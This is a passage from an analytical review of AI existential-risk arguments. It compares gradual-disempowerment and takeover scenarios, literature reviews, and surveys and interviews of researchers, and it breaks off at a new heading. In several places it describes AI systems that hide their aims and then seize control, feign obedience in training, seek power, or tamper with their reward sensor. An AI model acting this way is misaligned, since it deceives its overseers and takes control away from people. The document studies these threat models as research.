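Before explaining how people would lose influence, Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and governments serve people. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or going on strike. The larger reason, they argue, is that none of them can function without human work and thought. People rarely notice how much this dependence protects them because they have never lived without it.

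Human workers produce most goods, and human customers buy them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the output of the United States, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to labor. People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, it may take over the new tasks as well. Wages would then disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. The change could begin before AI can do the work, since few people will spend years learning a skill they expect a machine to take over.

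Culture has a similar safeguard. Harmful ideas have always needed human believers to spread, and a community that follows a ruinous idea tends to weaken, so the idea declines with it. This limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in models from other companies.

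Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

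The three changes would reinforce each other, and trying to fix one institution can put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. If the government also regulates culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains more control over what they hear.

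People could lose control without any AI system planning it, even if each system does exactly what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues blame the incentives that lead companies, governments and individuals to choose AI over people. The loss of control would involve many systems and could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in how it develops. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the harsher version as a flowchart in which businesses use AI widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. Kulveit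 and colleagues think extinction is a plausible result, but they would call a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived.

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people now regard that as a bad thing. His comparison challenges the claim that relative disempowerment is a catastrophe, but it doesn't address scenarios in which people cannot afford food.

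### Harms that accumulate

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies AI, distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A *decisive* risk comes from an abrupt, disastrous event, such as a superintelligence taking over. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the example she calls a "perfect storm". AI helps people manipulate one another and attack computer networks. Surveillance erodes trust, the economy becomes unstable, and people lose some of their rights. Each problem makes the others harder to fix, and society loses its ability to recover from shocks. Much of this could happen because people misuse obedient AI, so no system needs to have the wrong goals or gain power for itself. A permanent collapse would probably kill many people,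 though it need not kill everyone.

Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks differs from the distinction between accounts with and without a seizure. The accidental war Critch describes is a decisive risk, although no AI tries to take control. Christiano's scenario of influence-seeking AIs combines both kinds of risk, because society grows fragile over years and then breaks down suddenly.

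### Whether people would notice and correct the drift

The most common objection to these accounts is that people with well-aligned AI would see the trouble coming and use the AI to avoid it. Christiano made this objection to Critch, arguing that an automated chief executive that served its board would explain where events were heading, and that if food or oxygen ran short, aligned AI would work hard to secure them.

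The objection has less force against Christiano's own accounts, because he presents them as what may happen if researchers fail to solve the alignment problem. In his account of measurable goals, he expects many people to sense that something has gone wrong and some to demand reform, and for a while they manage to correct bad targets. Later the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so they turn to AI that also pursues something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind their rivals.

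In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people could not simply change their minds. Once they have delegated their work to the equivalent of a hundred billion employees, he said, they have no other way to get it done. The system they have built could also stop anyone who tried to reverse the decision.

Kulveit and colleagues have to answer the objection more directly, because their account is meant to hold even if each AI does what its user wants. They reply that the institutions people would use to correct the gradual loss of control are changing too. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising that help them replace more.

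Kulveit, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (February 2025), adds that critics often answer a concern about one institution by relying on another. They say the state will redistribute income, and when someone asks what will keep the state responsive, they point to democratic culture. He concedes that each answer is reasonable by itself, but argues that all these institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time.

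Kulveit also answers alignment researchers who expect future aligned AI to solve the problem. He allows that better thinking may be enough to solve it, but he asks whose wishes such an AI would serve. A large company or a government would probably build it, after years in which weaker AI had changed what those organizations wanted and how much they needed ordinary people. An AI could serve such an organization faithfully and still do little for everyone else.

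Jedlička's version of the objection does not rely on helpful AI. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes the harm worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it. Technologies do not spread by themselves, he writes, citing the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people may or may not walk through. How people respond to AI will depend on what they believe about it, and if they expect it to make them powerless, they may organize against it long before it does. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligent AI.

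He is right that a smooth decline with little serious conflict is unlikely, and that neither account has much detail on who would resist or how. But the wider group of accounts does include resistance. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies, and the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on income from AI and laws that require human oversight, but they expect these measures mostly to delay the loss of control unless many countries adopt them.

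Opposition could succeed if it came while people still did most of the work and if rival countries held back together. It might fail ten years later, when shutting down the AI would also shut down the food supply. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a struggle, but they do not establish who would win, and he expects that events might reverse, branch or change suddenly.

### Which accounts can both be true

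A person can worry about both a sudden takeover and a slow loss of influence. Kulveit considers the risk of a sudden takeover unacceptably high, and says that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first. He adds that the gradual process makes coups more likely. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* likewise treats gradual disempowerment as a danger that would remain if humanity survived the faster ones.

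The table below uses a stricter test, which two accounts pass if the processes they describe could both happen in the same future, either together or one after the other. Most pairs pass. For example, the harms that Kasirzadeh describes could weaken a country before an AI seized control of it.

Two accounts are incompatible if one needs a single dominant AI and the other needs many of similar strength, or if one moves too fast for the other. For example, a takeover within a year leaves no time for the slow changes in Christiano's account of measurable goals or in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Christiano's influence-seekers depend more on widespread use of AI than on a particular number of years, so they could also appear in a scenario like *AI 2027*. The accounts also predict different endings, but the last column ignores this because one process could begin a decline that another finished.

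| Account | Why the goals are wrong | How AI gains power | How many systems, and how fast | What happens to people | Cannot both be true with (all other pairs can) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom; Sable story | Bad specification or unpredictable training | Hides its aims, then takes control | One; a sudden jump | Extinction, or probably so | *AI 2027*; both of Christiano's accounts; Critch; Kulveit and colleagues |
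| Bensinger and colleagues | Unpredictable training | Wins through superior technology | Number left open; fast | Extinction | Christiano on measurable goals; Kulveit and colleagues |
| *AI 2027* | Training rewards the appearance of success | Becomes indispensable, then strikes | A few rivals; less than a year | Nearly everyone dies, or a small group rules | Bostrom; Sable story; Christiano on measurable goals; Kulveit and colleagues |
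| Carlsmith; Amodei | Several possible causes | Seeks power that people fail to check, or left open | One or many; any speed | Disempowerment, or left open | None |
| Christiano on measurable goals | People choose targets they can measure | People adopt whatever hits the targets | Many; years | They can no longer steer society; no deaths predicted | Bostrom; Sable story; Bensinger and colleagues; *AI 2027* |
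| Christiano on influence-seekers | Training produces systems that want influence | Makes itself useful until many systems fail together | Many; widespread use, then a sudden break | They lose control amid destruction; no death toll given | Bostrom; Sable story |
| Critch on the production web | Competition rewards production over human welfare | Companies hand over decisions to keep up | Many; slow or fast | Everyone dies as vital resources run out | Bostrom; Sable story |
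| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people, even if each AI does as its user asks | People hand over work and decisions | Many; gradual | They lose influence, and possibly necessities or their lives | Bostrom; Sable story; Bensinger and colleagues; *AI 2027* |
| Kasirzadeh | AI need not have wrong goals | AI need not gain power | Many; a slow build-up, then a trigger | Society collapses; no death toll given | None |

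## What reviews of the texts found, and how the arguments changed

Accounts can be compatible without having much in common, and someone who reads only a few famous texts may think advocates are more united, or more divided, than they are. Several researchers have compared larger numbers of texts, but their samples barely overlap. Few of the researchers set out to test the complaint about inconsistency, so it isn't obvious how their results bear on it.

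### Ten accounts sorted by their steps

In November 2022, a safety team at the AI company DeepMind published its *Threat Model Literature Review*, which covers ten accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. The team sorted the accounts by why the AI's goals go wrong and how those goals lead to catastrophe.

| Why the goals are wrong | What leads to catastrophe | Accounts |
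|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization | Power-seeking | Carlsmith; Christiano on influence-seekers; Cotra; Ngo; Shah |
| Goal misgeneralization | Power-seeking | Soares; Hubinger |
| Specification gaming | Power-seeking | Cohen and colleagues |
| Specification gaming | Interaction of many systems | Critch; Christiano on measurable goals |

Several of these accounts differ mainly in what they assume about training. Ajeya Cotra imagines a model that learns to look obedient because its trainers reward it for that. Once people can no longer check its work, it has reason to take control. Richard Ngo describes a similar process in three phases. Rohin Shah argues that a large search for programs that perform well will tend to find programs that plan ahead. Nate Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for his expectation that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations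 better than its good behavior does. Evan Hubinger concludes that training would probably favor a model that only pretends to share its makers' goal.

Michael Cohen and colleagues give the simplest example, in which people reward an AI for keeping a room at a certain temperature. A clever enough system could learn by experiment that its reward depends on the thermometer's reading rather than the room's actual temperature, and it would then tamper with the thermometer.

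Eight of the ten accounts end with AI systems seeking power that nobody meant them to have. A companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, proposed a consensus pathway in which a mix of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization leads to such power-seeking.

Most of these ten, like the takeover accounts compared earlier, agree about how AI would gain power. They agree less about how fast events move and what finally happens to people, which the team's two headings don't cover.

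The count of eight also depends on some close decisions. Christiano's later comments suggest that he meant his account of measurable goals to include power-seeking too, but the team analyzed the account without it, partly to keep it distinct from the others. If they had followed his comments, nine of the ten accounts would have ended the same way. The team also found it unclear whether Soares's account involves specification gaming. The team covered only some of the accounts then in circulation and judged them by how well they would help researchers choose alignment projects, not by how likely they were to be true.

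The accounts agree that AI would seek power, but the team's comments on each show that none had established this. Carlsmith says little about how developers would arrive at the systems he fears. Soares relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution. Christiano explains why a deceptive strategy would score well in training, but not why training would find it. Cohen and colleagues assume without much argument that an AI would want reward. In 2022 the team saw only limited evidence that existing systems developed a drive for power.

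The accounts also overlap. The team thought Carlsmith's argument included many of the others, and that Cotra's might make Ngo's unnecessary. If AI systems turn out not to seek power, eight accounts are all wrong, so they should not count as eight separate reasons to expect a catastrophe.

### How the sudden jump became less important

Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had reached a less reassuring conclusion in 2019. He compared the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with later arguments for making AI risk a priority and examined what each assumed.

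He found that Bostrom's case combined a failure of alignment, a sudden jump in ability, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. Much of the case depended on the jump. Without it, one system would have trouble gaining a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals. People could also learn by trial and error, and they would probably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail, which would make a treacherous turn less of a surprise.

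Later writers dropped one or more of the three. Christiano and Grace dropped the jump and kept the failure of alignment, but Adamczewski thought they left open whether a gradual loss of influence for human values would be an existential catastrophe. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. None of these dangers requires a jump or a failure of alignment, and Adamczewski judged that they would rarely be existential. He added that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated the people working on the problem.

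A researcher who reviewed the study explained that the jump matters less in the newer arguments because AI systems only have to be far ahead of people for human values to lose influence. An AI that took over the world alone would have to be far ahead of the next most capable AI. The reviewer was also unconvinced that people would fix misaligned systems early on, because a weak system might be useful despite being slightly misaligned, and the fault might be obvious but hard to repair.

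Another reader objected that Adamczewski had left out the many people who thought the jump was less than 50% likely, perhaps much less, but still worth preparing for. They have little to retract when the jump starts to look less likely, because they never predicted it.

Ngo, who shared Adamczewski's summary online, had published his own list earlier in 2019. It separated several arguments that people often treated as one. One was that an AI pursuing a single goal without limit would be dangerous, and another was that developers may fail to give a system the goal they intend. Others concerned AI built with present methods and the risk that people's own values may not hold up under unfamiliar conditions.

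Ngo thought the balance among these arguments had shifted over the previous decade. Researchers had come to worry more about giving a system the intended goal and less about an AI that rapidly improves itself, and more of them expected a slow takeoff. They also took the alignment of systems built with present methods more seriously, and had come to doubt the coherence arguments for expecting AI to pursue goals without limit.

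A participant from the field's early days disputed this history. He recalled that several of the supposedly new arguments had been there from the start, although nobody had written them up as clearly. Early writers had wanted a single AI in charge partly because they feared competition among many AIs would end badly. Ngo accepted that he was a newcomer with a limited view, and said he had meant to judge the field as a whole, not its founders.

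Some dates support the early participant. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young list people who had spoken favorably of various arguments for AI risk. They trace the worry about competition to the economist Robin Hanson in 2001. The worry that people will hand their decisions to more competent AI goes back, in their list, to Christiano in 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out. These arguments became more prominent later, but people did not invent them to replace the sudden-jump argument.

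### After ChatGPT

One group of researchers looked for another shift around the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared 884 posts about AI risk and alignment on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, from the year before the release and the year after it.

The researchers first read a small number of posts closely and found two ways of writing about risk. "Abstract" posts discussed future systems acting on their own, often using philosophical arguments. "Tangible" posts discussed people misusing existing systems, for example by cheaply removing a model's safety training. The researchers wrote 32 typical sentences of each kind and used a program to measure which set each post resembled more. In a test sample of 40 posts, the program's result matched the researchers' joint verdict 85% of the time.

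The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before the release to 39.5% after it. The researchers warned that this simple count probably overstates the change, because most posts mix the two styles, but stricter measures still showed a shift. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 had a smaller effect, which disappeared when they kept only the posts the program classified most confidently.

The timing suggests that advocates were responding to the release of a new system that anyone could misuse. But most posts after the release were still abstract, and the tangible ones were largely about misuse, such as criminals using a chatbot. Such warnings don't replace arguments about misaligned superintelligence, and the same person can believe both.

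The study also found that 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds, which counts against the idea of two rival camps. But that figure includes posts that the program could barely tell apart, and it falls to 2.3% among the clearest cases. The study also compares posts by kind rather than by year, so it can't show whether individual authors changed their minds or new people joined the discussion.

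### Academic papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for the arguments in academic journals instead. In September 2024 they searched two large databases and found 233 publications on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers not mainly about the subject, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

Bareis and colleagues describe the debate in the papers they reviewed as fragmented. Writers disagreed even about what they meant by dangerous AI. Many compared machines with people at games and tests, while others thought an AI would have to be conscious or self-aware before it could escape control. Estimates of the risk also varied widely. One philosopher they cite argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while two others suggest that building AI around language models could lower the chance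 of a catastrophe to about 0.05%.

The reviewers also found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or political conditions that dangerous AI would require. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that limits on hardware and falling research productivity would slow AI's progress.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence supports the criticism about missing material conditions better than this conclusion. They set out to expose hidden assumptions and persuasive language, and describe tendencies without counting how many papers share each one. Their sample also mixes advocates with critics, so some of the fragmentation is disagreement between the two sides.

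Many of the best-known accounts were not in the sample. Christiano and Critch published theirs as online posts, and Bostrom's best-known version is a book. None of the three depends on the AI being conscious. A critic who judged advocates by the journal papers would spend a lot of effort arguing against a claim about consciousness that leading advocates don't make. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss some views, but they mainly mean the views of critics.

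### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to break down arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview program, dating from April 2018 to March 2026. They first released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

Their system extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Two AI models did this separately, and a third combined their work. Two people checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning. They found no invented content, and neither had reservations about 196 of the chains.

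The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired each pessimistic argument with each optimistic one from a different speaker and looked for the premises on which the two conflicted. They counted only root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their others. The two columns below would match if people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it.

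| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers disagreed mostly about what AI will do and what will cause it. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI capabilities to grow gradually and good AI systems to help people recover from failures, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure would leave no chance to recover.

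These comparisons are between optimists and pessimists, so they don't measure how much pessimists disagree with one another. The study does offer some evidence on that, because Koçak and colleagues also sorted the causal stories behind each side's conclusions about existential risk into 38 groups for one side and 32 for the other. The most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans, appeared in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. The most common optimistic story, that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon, appeared in 10 chains from 10 speakers.

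People who expect things to go well therefore have dozens of explanations too. The numbers depend on how finely the software separates one explanation from another, and the guests of one podcast don't represent either side as a whole. Even so, a critic who thinks the number of explanations discredits the pessimistic conclusion would have to say the same of the optimistic one.

### Ten arguments and the people who judged them

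Grace and Young were not trying to sort scenarios. They collected lines of reasoning and printed counterarguments beside each one:

1. People will build highly capable AI agents whose goals conflict with human welfare.
2. AI will be like a second species that is more capable than humans, who dominate less capable animals.
3. People will hand decisions to AI because it makes them better.
4. AI will speed up events until people can no longer steer them.
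5. AI will give some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic.
6. AI will help people develop other catastrophic technologies.
7. Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work inside.
8. AI will intensify competition that harms everyone involved.
9. AI will have very large effects, and large effects bring large risks.
10. Experts consider the risk substantial.

Grace and Young warn that the ten arguments often concern the same scenario or rely on the same evidence. The first two, for example, could be descriptions of the same takeover. Many people are also listed under more than one argument. Carlsmith and Ngo each appear under three, and Bostrom, Christiano and Cotra each appear under two. Young was only about 80% confident that each person endorsed the argument beside their name, but this overlap makes it hard to assign each argument to a separate faction.

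Grace and Young invited readers of their blog and of LessWrong to vote on whether each of the ten arguments was compelling. The voters were self-selected from two audiences that already follow the subject, so the polls are little evidence of what anyone else thinks. LessWrong voters found the argument from expert opinion the least compelling, which surprised one reader. Others replied that experts had a poor record of predicting AI, and that citing their opinion doesn't explain how the danger works. Another voter, who was worried about AI, found that none of the ten arguments explained the reasons for that worry very well.

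The voters may have been answering different questions. One reader of the AI Impacts blog had voted on whether catastrophe was likely, often saying no, but noticed that some of the arguments claimed only that it was possible.

Grace and Young's follow-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (September 2024), reported on about 570 members of the American public. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3%.

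Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it did little to raise their estimates. In an early round that also included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Grace describes the survey as small and unchecked, but it still gives a reason not to judge an argument by how persuasive people say it is.

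### Learning, or attachment to the conclusion

The arguments changed, at least in emphasis, but many advocates still believed that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In his 2019 list, Ngo treated this as a warning sign, because people who keep a conclusion after giving up their reasons for it may have become attached to it.

In the discussion that followed, Ngo considered three explanations for the apparent change in arguments. The original advocates might have changed their minds. They might have kept their views while newcomers drawn in by the old arguments rejected them and developed others. Or people might have misunderstood the original advocates, and only the emphasis had changed. Ngo thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and he doubted that any one explanation covered everything.

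The early participant replied that researchers working on a real danger would also revise their arguments, so some revision should not count against them. Ngo agreed, but he had found more revision than he previously thought there was, and this made the original arguments seem somewhat less impressive to him. He still thought they were very good.

Some evidence suggests that advocates changed their arguments in response to progress in AI. One commenter attributed the shift away from self-improvement to AI's successes at narrower tasks. The commenter explained that if developers can build a dangerous system directly, advocates could drop the claim that a weaker system would improve itself until it became dangerous, and still reach the same conclusion. LessWrong users also shifted their attention after a new system was released.

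The conclusion has also partly changed. Adamczewski thinks Christiano and Grace dropped the claim that an existential catastrophe was likely when they dropped the idea of a sudden jump. MacAskill and Critch don't rely on a jump either. MacAskill gives a much lower probability of catastrophe than MIRI does, but Critch's estimate is still high.

The evidence of attachment is less direct. Adamczewski found that the new arguments were worked out in less detail than the one they were replacing, yet people continued to give AI high priority. If their case had depended heavily on the jump, they should have become less confident when they lost that argument, at least until someone had worked out the alternatives. He also found it hard to tell which argument people relied on, which makes it easy to move from one to another without noticing.

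A group's conclusion can also stay the same because its membership changes, rather than because individuals refuse to give it up. One of Adamczewski's readers suggested that the community had come to include people who had worried about misuse all along. People who stop believing in the danger also have less reason to keep writing about it. A review of advocates' texts will therefore find a steady conclusion even if many individuals have abandoned it.

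Following the same advocates over time would better distinguish these explanations. An advocate who was learning would become less confident when a favorite argument failed, and more confident only when a new argument brought new evidence. The studies described here compare texts, so they can show that the arguments changed but not how each person's confidence changed.

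## What surveys and interviews of researchers found

Many safety researchers have never published an account of how a misaligned superintelligence would cause harm, and those who have don't always publish the one they find most likely. Surveys and interviews are a way to ask them directly. The results depend a great deal on who answers, because people who work on AI safety see these risks differently from people who work on AI in general.

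### Dividing up one catastrophe

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56%) answered. The researchers worked independently or at organizations such as MIRI, AI Impacts and the Future of Humanity Institute. As a group, they are much closer to the advocates than AI researchers as a whole are, though not all of them argue in public that AI is dangerous.

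Survey respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. They then gave the probability that each of five scenarios, or "other scenarios", explained it.

| Scenario | What the survey described |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination", and the future contains very little that people value |
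| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
| Measurable goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
| War | Humans fight a war that developments in AI have made worse, and the catastrophe would not have happened without those developments |
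| Misuse | One or more actors deliberately misuse AI, other than in such a war |

The superintelligence scenario comes from Bostrom's book, while the influence-seeking and measurable-goals scenarios are Christiano's two accounts.

As a group, the respondents divided probability fairly evenly among the scenarios. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other scenarios". An even split across six options would give each about 17%.

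Few respondents divided their probability so evenly. Almost two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and another quarter answered 20% or more.

One way to judge the size of this disagreement is to take the average distance between people's answers and the group's mean. If everyone had given the same answer, the distance would be zero. If the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option, a sixth of them would be about 83 points from the mean for any one option and the rest about 17 points away:

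(1/6 × 83) + (5/6 × 17) ≈ 28 percentage points

The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, so the respondents were roughly one-third to two-thirds of the way from complete agreement to complete polarization. The median respondent also reported low confidence, 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6.

These figures don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because the question assumes that one has happened. Two researchers could put the total risk at 2% and 60% and both give the superintelligence scenario a 15% share. Their survey answers would be identical, although the first would see a 0.3% chance of that scenario and the second a 9% chance. An even split is therefore compatible with any total, and whether several rival pathways should raise or lower that total is a separate question.

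Shares can also change for reasons unrelated to the scenario itself. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that these people may have decided some other catastrophe would probably happen first, rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff.

Some of the disagreement was about risks other than misaligned AI. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control of the future, which leaves half for war, misuse and everything else. The popularity of "other scenarios" is awkward for advocates, because most of the ones that some respondents described had no public write-up, so nobody outside the field could have examined them.

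The survey's central definition was also flawed, because it counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this could include a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-aligned AI would have prevented the war. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett agreed that they should have been clearer. They also acknowledged that the scenarios could overlap, and advised people to treat the results as a rough guide.

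The answers are also old. The survey took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. It predated the accounts by Critch, Carlsmith, and Kulveit and colleagues described earlier, so it couldn't include questions that named those accounts.

### Seventeen interviews

Interviews let researchers describe in their own words how AI might cause harm, which a survey with fixed options can't do. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the research organization FAR AI, reports on interviews with 17 safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each expert whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen.

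The most common answer was a takeover by misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two rejected. Four leaned strongly toward uncertainty, expecting a chain of events too complicated for any simple story. The interviewer often had to press people for a concrete example. These counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview and people may have held views they didn't mention.

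Even people who thought an AI takeover was possible imagined it differently. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR AI, did not think it required superintelligence. He suggested that a system about as capable as himself could pose a serious risk if it could cheaply run a thousand copies of itself. Nora Belrose expected that any AI that took over would be a military one, since it would already have weapons. She put the chance of a takeover at only about 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, and put the chance of that at about 5%.

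Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the usual story, argued that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people mean. He had expected that if the classic danger were real, AI would keep misreading simple requests. He still thought AI might take over, but on a person's instructions.

Other interviewees described ways people could lose control that don't begin with AI seizing power. Daniel Filan imagined AIs running an economy that barely needs people and eventually confining them to a "wildlife preserve type thing", perhaps Australia. Gillian Hadfield worried about AI becoming part of banking and law without learning to follow society's rules. She feared that people would stop trusting those institutions, as depositors lose trust in a failing bank, and that the economy might never recover.

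The interviews also suggest that some safety researchers still expect a sudden jump in AI ability. The interviewer counted five people's views on a very fast takeoff, and four of them thought it likely, though they disagreed about how fast it would be. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from largely familiar to having superhuman AI "running amok" in less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected several months to a couple of years. Two people discussed whether one AI or many would end up in control, and both thought one was more likely.

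Nine of the 17 said the field had relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Jamie Bernardi, for example, suggested that if AI systems seek power, they may have learned to do so from humans, which is similar to a possibility Amodei later described. Evan Hubinger defended the early theoretical work, saying that researchers had no highly capable general-purpose systems to experiment on at the time.

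The interviewer found more opposition to the standard story than expected and concluded that the field is more divided than outsiders may think. But the sample was partly chosen to include diverse opinions, so it was likely to make the field look divided. Nobody from MIRI was available, which left out some of the people most committed to the takeover story, and everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these views exist among safety experts, but not of how common each one is.

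### AI experts in general

Most people who work on AI do not work on safety, and larger surveys have tried to include them. The closest successor to the 2020 survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 international AI experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people anonymously give ratings and reasons over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said.

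The experts rated 24 risks for the next five years and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organizations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimates included 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

These percentages can't be used to update the 2020 shares. The experts didn't assume that a catastrophe had happened, and they judged each risk separately, so the figures can overlap and need not add up to 100%. "Catastrophic" could also mean a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

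The categories also hide disagreement about how harm would happen. Dangerous capabilities could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or an accident, but experts gave one rating for all three. An expert who feared terrorists and another who feared a treacherous turn could therefore give identical answers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm.

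In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked instead at the beliefs that make experts worried or skeptical. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 participants, about 66% described themselves as academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and only 9% worked on AI safety. The averages he gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered that part of the survey.

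Participants said how strongly they agreed with nine statements. Field found that certain answers tended to go together, and he sorted them into two worldviews:

- In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and others overstate the catastrophic risks.
- In the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

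These clusters group statements, and respondents don't divide neatly between them. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to study it.

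Field also asked how familiar respondents were with ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point that power helps with almost any goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that others overstate the risks. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, their opinions barely changed.

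His survey mostly covers AI experts' views on whether AI is dangerous, and he did not ask them to choose among pathways to harm. But when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant wrote that it was the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI instead of slow harms to society, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world.

### Forecasters who tried to find their disagreement

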